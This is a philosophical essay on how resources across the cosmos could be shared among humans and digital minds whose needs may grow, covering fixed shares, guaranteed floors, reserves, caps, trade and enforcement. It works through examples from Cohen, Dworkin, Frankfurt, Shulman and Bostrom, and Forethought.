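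Yet Cohen doesn't think people must accept every cheap cure. Someone who loves the difficult music of Alban Berg might refuse a free therapy that would rid him of the taste, and Cohen thinks a publicly funded concert hall might still be right for him, because he doesn't love the music for its expense. Similarly, a person could refuse to forget her children even if remembering them forever took more and more hardware. Cohen judges a desire differently when the expense is part of what the person wants. If a believer's god demands a monument that is a burden to build, others need not relieve him of that burden. Nor would they need to provide a galaxy for someone who wants to waste it to prove that she can.

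A person's needs can be too large to meet even when she is not to blame for them. If they keep growing by 2% a year, giving her more only postpones the problem. In a 1995 postscript, Arneson concedes that a serious attempt to give everyone equal prospects could use all available resources on a few extremely unfortunate people. Those people would still be badly off, and everyone else would be hardly better off than them. He concludes that equality is one value among several and should sometimes give way to others.

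### Deciding for people who do not exist yet

Another reason to let shares grow is that people who would fix them now don't know what they are deciding about. We don't usually hold adults to bargains they made at five. A person who accepts a fixed share today may understand her future self's needs no better than a five-year-old understands an adult's, yet her future self will be bound by the choice.

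This is a good reason to avoid small or hasty shares, but it supports growing shares less clearly. Larger minds could need less than we expect. A growing share also requires someone to judge how much each person needs. An enlarged person would probably know more about her own needs than anyone smaller could, but she would gain by exaggerating them, and smaller minds might be unable to check. Under fixed shares, nobody has to measure needs, so the father in Dworkin's example can divide his estate into five equal parts without finding out how much his son enjoys champagne.

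We can think about this ignorance in terms of insurance. Dworkin asks how much insurance people would buy against a handicap if they didn't know whether they would have it, and Cohen reports that Dworkin suggested the same test for people who are naturally gloomy. The test could also be applied to desires that grow. Suppose the ten people in the table know that one of them, chosen at random, will come to need 1,000 units to be half satisfied. If they want the highest average satisfaction, they should agree to give that person about 76% of the total. She would then be 88% satisfied, and the others, with 270 units each, would still be 99.6% satisfied. The average would be 98.5%, compared with 94.9% under fixed shares and 90.8% under equal satisfaction.

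So people who expected their desires to grow moderately, and thought this growth was a matter of luck, should want shares that can increase a great deal. But if the unlucky person will need a million units to be half satisfied, the best agreement gives her exactly the tenth she started with, because extra resources would do so little for her. If she becomes about a quarter harder to satisfy than that, she gets nothing. Insurance also works badly when people can choose whether to make a claim. Once the others had promised larger shares to people whose desires grew, anyone tempted to enlarge her mind would have less reason to hold back.

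### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

These figures are based on the assumptions that nobody can be more than 100% satisfied and that everyone's full satisfaction counts equally. If a larger mind can also have far more well-being than a smaller one, the result may reverse. Shulman and Bostrom quote a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) about "utility monsters", which gain enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose. Utilitarians want to maximize total welfare, so they seem to have to sacrifice everyone to such a monster.

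Louis gets the most under a rule that makes everyone equally satisfied, because he is bad at turning resources into satisfaction. A utility monster is extremely good at it, so it gets the most under a rule that maximises total satisfaction. Either rule can give one person nearly everything. If satisfaction follows the logarithmic curve and one person in a group of ten gains a thousand times as much as each of the others from every tenfold increase in resources, total satisfaction is highest when she has about 99% of the resources. She would get almost exactly the same share under equal satisfaction if she were instead a thousand times harder to satisfy.

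Parfit found it difficult to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives, but he pointed out that a huge population raises the same problem without requiring one. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, beings far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Some of these ways depend on a particular theory of well-being, but only one has to work for super-beneficiaries to be possible.

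Evolution may have made the worst pains much more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal can add nearly as many. Engineers could design digital minds without this imbalance, whose pleasures were as intense as the worst torture is now. They could also give digital minds preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist.

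A mind's size might also affect its well-being, but Shulman and Bostrom don't assume that larger is better. If well-being rose only as the square root of size, a mind a thousand times larger than ours would have about 32 times our well-being, and a thousand ordinary minds would be a much better use of the same matter. If it rose as the cube of size, as Yudkowsky once supposed for the value of a life, the large mind would have a billion times our well-being. So an enlarged human might be a utility monster, or might waste resources that could support many smaller minds.

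The problem remains even if we reject utilitarianism. Suppose a government pays every person an equal basic income, and digital minds count as people. If one digital mind and all its copies each made a new copy every year, they would outnumber today's humans after 33 years, and ten years later humans would get about a thousandth of the budget. Paying people according to how much they benefit would be even worse for humans because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, the money that buys a human one more day of life might buy a digital mind a year.

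Suppose that everyone's share of the cosmos is proportional to their needs, and that one person's needs grow by 2% a year while those of the other 8.3 billion people stay constant. She would be entitled to half of everything after about 1,150 years, and to 99% about 230 years after that. Even if everyone else's needs grew by 1.9% a year, she would be entitled to half after about 23,000 years. Other people could protect their shares only by making their needs grow as fast as hers, so a rule meant to respect people's desires would push contented people to cultivate desires they never wanted. If they all succeeded, shares would be equal again, but everyone's needs would be far harder to meet.

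Cohen's theory gives more protection than this, because he wouldn't compensate people for growth they chose and he cares about resources as well as welfare. He discusses another of Dworkin's examples, Jude, who was happy with very little until he read Hemingway and wanted to watch bullfights. Even with the money to travel to Spain, Jude would have less than other people and be only as satisfied as they are. A strict rule of equal opportunity for welfare would keep him poor, since he could have suppressed the new desire. Cohen sees no obvious injustice in paying for the trip, though he thinks Jude should accept somewhat less than a normal income because he is so easily pleased. This would protect people with modest desires from losing everything, but they would still get less than others because of their modesty.

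Enforcing fixed shares could also prevent an enormous amount of good. A contented person might use a millionth of her galaxies and leave the rest idle when a super-beneficiary could fill them with wonderful lives. Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of such beings could be a moral catastrophe. Their compromise leaves humans a fixed 0.01% of all resources, which a utilitarian would consider about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They compare this to how societies already protect some minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

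### Whether everyone can have enough

A tiny guaranteed share fits well with the view that justice is about each person having enough. Harry Frankfurt defended this view in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), arguing that equality has no moral value in itself. If he is right, a person with a billion stars has no complaint merely because someone else has a trillion.

The difficulty is defining "enough". According to *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, Frankfurt means a level at which a person can reasonably be content, which may vary with their aims and circumstances. Among people like us, the differences are manageable. Suppose that the ten people in the table have enough when they are 99% satisfied. At first this takes 99 units each, or 990 in total, less than a tenth of what they have. But once one of them needs 1,000 units to be half satisfied, she needs 99,000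 to have enough, almost ten times the total supply. If the others keep helping whoever is proportionally furthest from having enough, all ten end up with about a tenth of what they each need.

A threshold that stays at 99 units avoids this. All ten people can have that much however large one of them becomes, and 9,010 units are left over. Equal satisfaction would leave everyone 90.8% satisfied. If the person who has grown received the whole remainder instead, she would be 90.1% satisfied and the other nine would be 99% satisfied. So a fixed minimum doesn't stop shares above it from growing with desires, and in this example it barely lowers her satisfaction.

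But a fixed threshold can't rest on contentment alone. Aesop's fox lowered his desires to fit what he could reach, but New Rambler Review's *Why Equality Matters* points out that people surrounded by luxury may refuse to be content with plenty. Frankfurt accepts that someone who comes to want less needs less to have enough. On that view, a person who edited her desires to be modest would lower the share she is guaranteed, while a neighbour who let his desires grow would raise his.

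The alternative is to define "enough" by what a good life requires, whatever the person wants. Cohen quotes Thomas Scanlon's example of a man who would go without decent food to build a monument to his god. Scanlon says the man's claim to help with the monument isn't as strong as a claim to help with getting enough to eat, even if the monument matters just as much to him. By this standard, an enlarged person's wish for another galaxy would be much less urgent than an ordinary person's need for food and energy. Her claim is harder to judge if she needs the energy of a whole star just to stay conscious. It would be harsh to treat her survival as no more urgent than a monument, but if it counts as much as a human's need for food, the guaranteed minimum would grow with the size of the mind.

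## Terms a compromise could contain, with a worked example

A compromise over the cosmic endowment could guarantee a minimum, hold some resources in reserve, cap how fast shares may grow, allow trade, or set dates for renegotiation. It doesn't have to freeze everyone's share or give people whatever they come to want. How well each term works depends on whose needs grow, which is easiest to see with two people and a small pool of resources.

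### Two people and 100 units

*On Environmental Justice, Part II* describes a case called "Dividing the Manna", in which Adam and Ben have 200 units of a resource that they can turn into other goods. Everyone who favours equal division agrees that each should get 100. Time plays no part in that case, and nobody's needs change. Suppose instead that A and B share a pool of 100 units. A needs 1 unit in every period, while B's need starts at 1 unit and doubles each period.

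With 50 units each, A can meet her needs for 50 periods. B uses 31 units in his first five periods and has 19 left, but he needs 32 for the sixth. If both instead draw whatever they need from the pool, they use 69 units in the first six periods, 6 for A and 63 for B. They would need 65 for the seventh, and only 31 remain. So B gains one period, and A loses up to 44.

A loses all 44 periods only if the last 31 units go towards B's seventh period, which needs more than that. If A gets them instead, she lasts through period 37 and loses 13 periods. A larger pool makes the trade-off worse. With a million units, dividing them by need would still give B only one extra period, and A could lose almost 500,000.

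Now suppose that B's needs rise by one unit each period, from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and so on. He lasts nine periods on 50 units, and both of them last twelve if they share the pool according to need. A still loses up to 38 periods, which is not much better than 44, but she loses about 13 for each period B gains, instead of 44. A loses far less if B's needs grow more slowly. If they rise by a tenth of a unit each period, sharing by need lets B last 29 periods instead of 23, and A loses at most 21.

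Other rules fall between these extremes or set aside part of the pool. The table gives the number of periods for which each rule fully provides for A and B, using amounts invented for the comparison:

| Rule | If B's needs double each period | If B's needs rise by 1 each period |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units each, fixed once | A 50, B 5 | A 50, B 9 |
| 10 units each, and 80 for other purposes | A 10, B 3 | A 10, B 4 |
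| 25 units each, and 50 in reserve for whoever runs out first | A 25, B 6 | A 25, B 11 |
| Each draws what they need, up to 70 units in total | A 30, B 6 | A 30, B 11 |
| 50 units each, with one equal redivision after period 5 | A 37, B 6 | A 45, B 10 |
| The pool follows needs without limit | A 6, B 6 | A 12, B 12 |

If B's needs stay at 1 unit, every rule except the second provides for both through period 50. So if A is right that needs won't grow, and B doesn't exaggerate his, she gives up nothing by agreeing to a reserve, a cap or a redivision.

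### Fixed shares and guaranteed floors

In the notes to *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler proposed equal shares that would be fixed once. Each resident of Earth would receive an equal part of everything in the universe that nobody yet owned on "Inheritance Day", which he set for 12 April 2011, according to Hal Finney's *Re: Land rights* (2001). This rule protects people like A whether or not other people's desires grow, and leaves people like B to deal with the consequences if their own desires grow. It also takes less enforcement than most, because nobody has to find out what anyone needs. Somebody still has to stop theft, though, and Finney thought distant owners would find this hard, whereas settlers who live on their land can see intruders arrive.

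A compromise could guarantee a minimum share, as epsilon-magnanimity suggests. Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01% for humans is one version. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes another, in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their idea of utopia and a smaller group of utilitarians takes all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups then get nearly everything they want. If the Milky Way has 100 billion stars, it would provide about 12 for each person now alive.

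If desires stay satiable, a floor can satisfy almost everyone and leave nearly all of the endowment for other purposes. The floor in the table serves A badly only because it is so small compared with her needs. If all the mass of 12 stars could be turned into energy, it would supply her with 10 kilowatts for about 7 × 10³⁶ years. If her use grew by 2% a year, it would last about 4,100 years, compared with 5,283 for an equal share of all the reachable galaxies. So even for her, most of the loss comes from her own growth. The greater danger is that whoever holds the rest of the endowment becomes strong enough to take the floor away.

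### Reserves and reviews

A reserve helps people whose desires grow later, and the others lose little if nobody claims it. The best-known version comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the team moved its ideas for auctioning galaxies out of the main text for fear of putting off policymakers in Washington.

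The LessWrong essay *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* reports that the plan's supplement on space also discusses releasing resources in stages. People would receive a tenth of all resources immediately, another tenth after a hundred years, a third tenth after a thousand, and so on. If each wait were ten times as long as the last, the final tenth would arrive after ten billion years. Somebody would have to settle the reserved galaxies long before then, because unreached galaxies keep moving out of range.

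The essay's own version would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now, and leave each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later contest or civic process. At the density of stars near the Sun, the first shell would contain at most about 17 million stars, or one for every 500 people. The second shell would have seven times the volume of the first. Later rounds could correct the mistakes of earlier ones, but people who had used their first allocation to enlarge their minds might win the later contests. The essay says the rules would have to adjust for that. A reader objects that people could also copy themselves to collect more. The reply is that a person and her clones could count as one claimant. That would work for exact copies, but someone would have to decide when a copy had changed enough to count as a separate claimant.

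Renegotiation at set dates goes further than a reserve because it reopens shares that people already hold. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, but it doesn't propose the redivision in the table. That redivision does well partly by luck, because 64 units remain after five periods and half of that is exactly the 32 that B needs next. A second redivision after period ten would take half of A's remaining 27 units and meet about 1% of B's next need.

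Redividing what is left also penalizes saving. By the first review A has spent 5 units and B has spent 31, yet they get equal shares of the remainder. If A knew the review was coming, she would have reason to use up her share or hide it. Reviews work better if they can change only the reserve, or if they count what people have already used against their new shares. Reviews are also slow over cosmic distances, since a new agreement made on Earth would take about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda.

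### Shares that grow under a cap

In the table, a cap of 70 units gives B the same 6 periods as a rule that follows needs without limit, but it leaves A with 30 periods instead of 6. A cap lets people grow somewhat, and everyone else knows in advance the most they can lose. Enforcing it requires measuring what each person has used, but not how satisfied they are. This rule was made up for comparison and is not a published proposal.

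A cap could instead limit how fast shares grow. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Continuous Improvement* suggested a similar rule for having children. Each newborn would get a "resource token" that the holder could use to have one child from about age 100. Everyone alive would also get an extra token in years 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. People could have any number of children if they lived long enough, but they would wait longer and longer between them. The reader says the number of tokens would grow at most as the square of time.

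If nobody dies, the population grows faster than the square of time. Each child born using a birth token gets one too, so every family line adds a person every century forever. The extra tokens go to everyone alive and start more lines, and each handout multiplies the number of lines by more than the last one did. Suppose one person starts the scheme and the extra tokens arrive in centuries 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. There would be about 35,000 people after 32 centuries and 1.2 million after 64, a 34-fold increase, compared with a fourfold increase if the population grew with the square of time.

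An easy repair is to drop the birth tokens and give everyone three tokens at each handout. The population then quadruples whenever the date doubles, so it grows with the square of time. With one token at each handout, it grows in proportion to time.

The same calendar could govern shares. Suppose everyone starts with a billionth of an equal share and may double it in centuries 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. They would reach their full equal shares after about 54 billion years. Until then, everyone would have another increase to look forward to, and nobody's growth would take anything from anyone else. This would suit someone whose needs grow by a fixed amount each year, but it would frustrate someone whose needs grow by 2% a year, because her needs would rise sevenfold before her share first doubled.

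### Trade and the drift of holdings

Trade lets resources go to those who want more of them without anyone having to judge whose needs are real. If A only wants to live for 20 periods, she can sell B 30 of her 50 units and lose nothing. B then has 80 units, enough for six periods if his needs double each period, or twelve if they rise by one unit each period. But if A wants to live for all 50 periods, she has no units to spare.

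Renting can be better than selling if the resource is a steady flow. In *Splitting the Sun equally*, each person owns one nine-billionth of the Sun's output, which is more than 2,000 times the power humanity now uses. Anyone whose solar panels collect more than that has to rent the extra from other owners, and the state matches them with the cheapest unclaimed slice. Uncollected sunlight is lost, so A can rent out whatever she doesn't use without shortening her own future, and she can stop if her needs grow. In *Efficient and Just Implementation of Equal Rights to Natural Opportunities*, Tideman defends a similar principle for land and other natural resources, under which people who receive more than an equal share should compensate those who receive less.

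If people can sell their shares outright, those who want more will probably accumulate them. Forethought expects people with diminishing returns to trade most of their resources to people with linear preferences, partly because people with linear preferences will take bigger risks. For example, they would give up secure resources near Earth for a larger amount far away, even though aliens might already have settled there.

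Suppose that 99% of people are satisfied, and that every century they sell or give away 1% of what they hold to the remaining 1%. After about 6,800 years, the minority owns half of everything. After 100,000 years, each satisfied person has about 1/23,000 of her original share. If she started with 240 billion stars, she still has about ten million.

The drift therefore does little harm to people who stay satisfied, as long as the new owners leave them alone. A reader of *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* doubts that the new owners would, because people who own more can use their wealth to take more, for example by paying for favourable laws. Drift also harms anyone who sells early and wants more later. The essay compares tradable claims to the vouchers for state companies that ordinary Russians received after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within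 a decade a few people controlled the companies.

The essay would therefore ban sales altogether, along with loans against a share and thousand-year leases. It points out that the law already stops people from selling their organs or signing away their Social Security benefits. A ban protects people from their early mistakes, but it blocks the sale of A's spare 30 units. The waiting period that the *AI 2040* supplement considers seems a better compromise to people who expect to learn what they want within a few centuries. It gives less protection to people whose desires might change after a million years.

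A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that a mass sale could happen, because giving everyone a slice of the cosmos would flood the market. Even if buyers offered all the wealth on Earth, roughly $500 trillion, each share would sell for only about $60,000, which seems very little for 240 billion stars. But someone who owns less than $10,000 might well accept it, so the poorest people could be the first to sell.

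### Paying for things that everyone values

People with linear preferences can do better without acquiring each other's shares by jointly funding goods they all value, as in Forethought's example of self-sims (simulated copies of oneself). In a more detailed version, ten billion people each have $10,000 to spend on basic goods with diminishing returns, copies of themselves, or "consensium", which stands for anything they all value, such as new civilisations full of happy people. A person gets 0.025 points of value from each dollar she spends on her own copies, but only five trillionths of a point from each dollar anyone spends on consensium.

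If they act alone, each person spends $400 on basic goods and $9,600 on copies, and gets 260 points. If they can bind themselves to act together, each extra dollar a person pays brings ten billion dollars of consensium, which is worth 0.05 points to her. Each then spends $100 on basic goods and $9,900 on consensium, and gets 505 points. In effect, they agree to reserve 1% for personal needs and give the rest to a common purpose.

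The agreement is hard to sustain, because a person who kept spending $9,600 on copies while everyone else paid would get about 755 points. Forethought finds that this is difficult to prevent with voluntary contracts, even with superintelligent help. People could edit themselves to stop valuing consensium and so avoid paying. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely and letting governments tax people to fund the common goods they vote for.

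The deal also needs more than five billion participants, because a person in the example values copies five billion times as much as consensium. It would do nothing for A and B on their own. It would also fail among people who spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods regardless of how much good each dollar does, which is roughly how people give to charity today. And everyone may value something bad, such as the excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

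None of this makes anyone satiable, since each person would still gain from having more to spend. But B values consensium equally no matter who pays for it, so if A already spends her surplus on it, B has less reason to want that surplus for himself.

### Enforcing an agreement between the stars

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* assumes that property rights will last, and *On Owning Galaxies* attributes this belief to a lack of imagination about the future. Distance alone is a serious problem for such rights. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to find out and respond, and each would prefer to leave the fighting to others.

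The essay suggests that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent AI, called the "nightwatchman". It would stay stronger than anyone in the colony it travelled with, and would not let any further probe leave without a copy of itself. It could protect property locally, check that distant partners were keeping their contracts, and perhaps collect taxes.

How much the nightwatchman would have to watch depends on the agreement. To protect fixed shares or a floor, it mainly has to stop people from seizing what isn't theirs. To protect a reserve, it also has to guard places that nobody has a claim to yet. To enforce a cap, it has to track how much each owner uses and recognise copies, and to enforce a ban on sales, it has to look for disguised leases. Shares based on need would require the most intrusive monitoring, because the nightwatchman would have to inspect people's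 minds to check whether they were telling the truth.

Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code. A mistake in the code could last for billions of years, but if the code is too easy to change, someone may rewrite it for their own benefit. Identical nightwatchmen could all share the same bug. Varied designs avoid that, but each new design adds another chance that one will fail.

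The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried the settled galaxies out of each other's reach. Ord estimates that this will take about 150 billion years for our Local Group. After that, the group's members could not lose anything to outsiders or claim a larger share from elsewhere.
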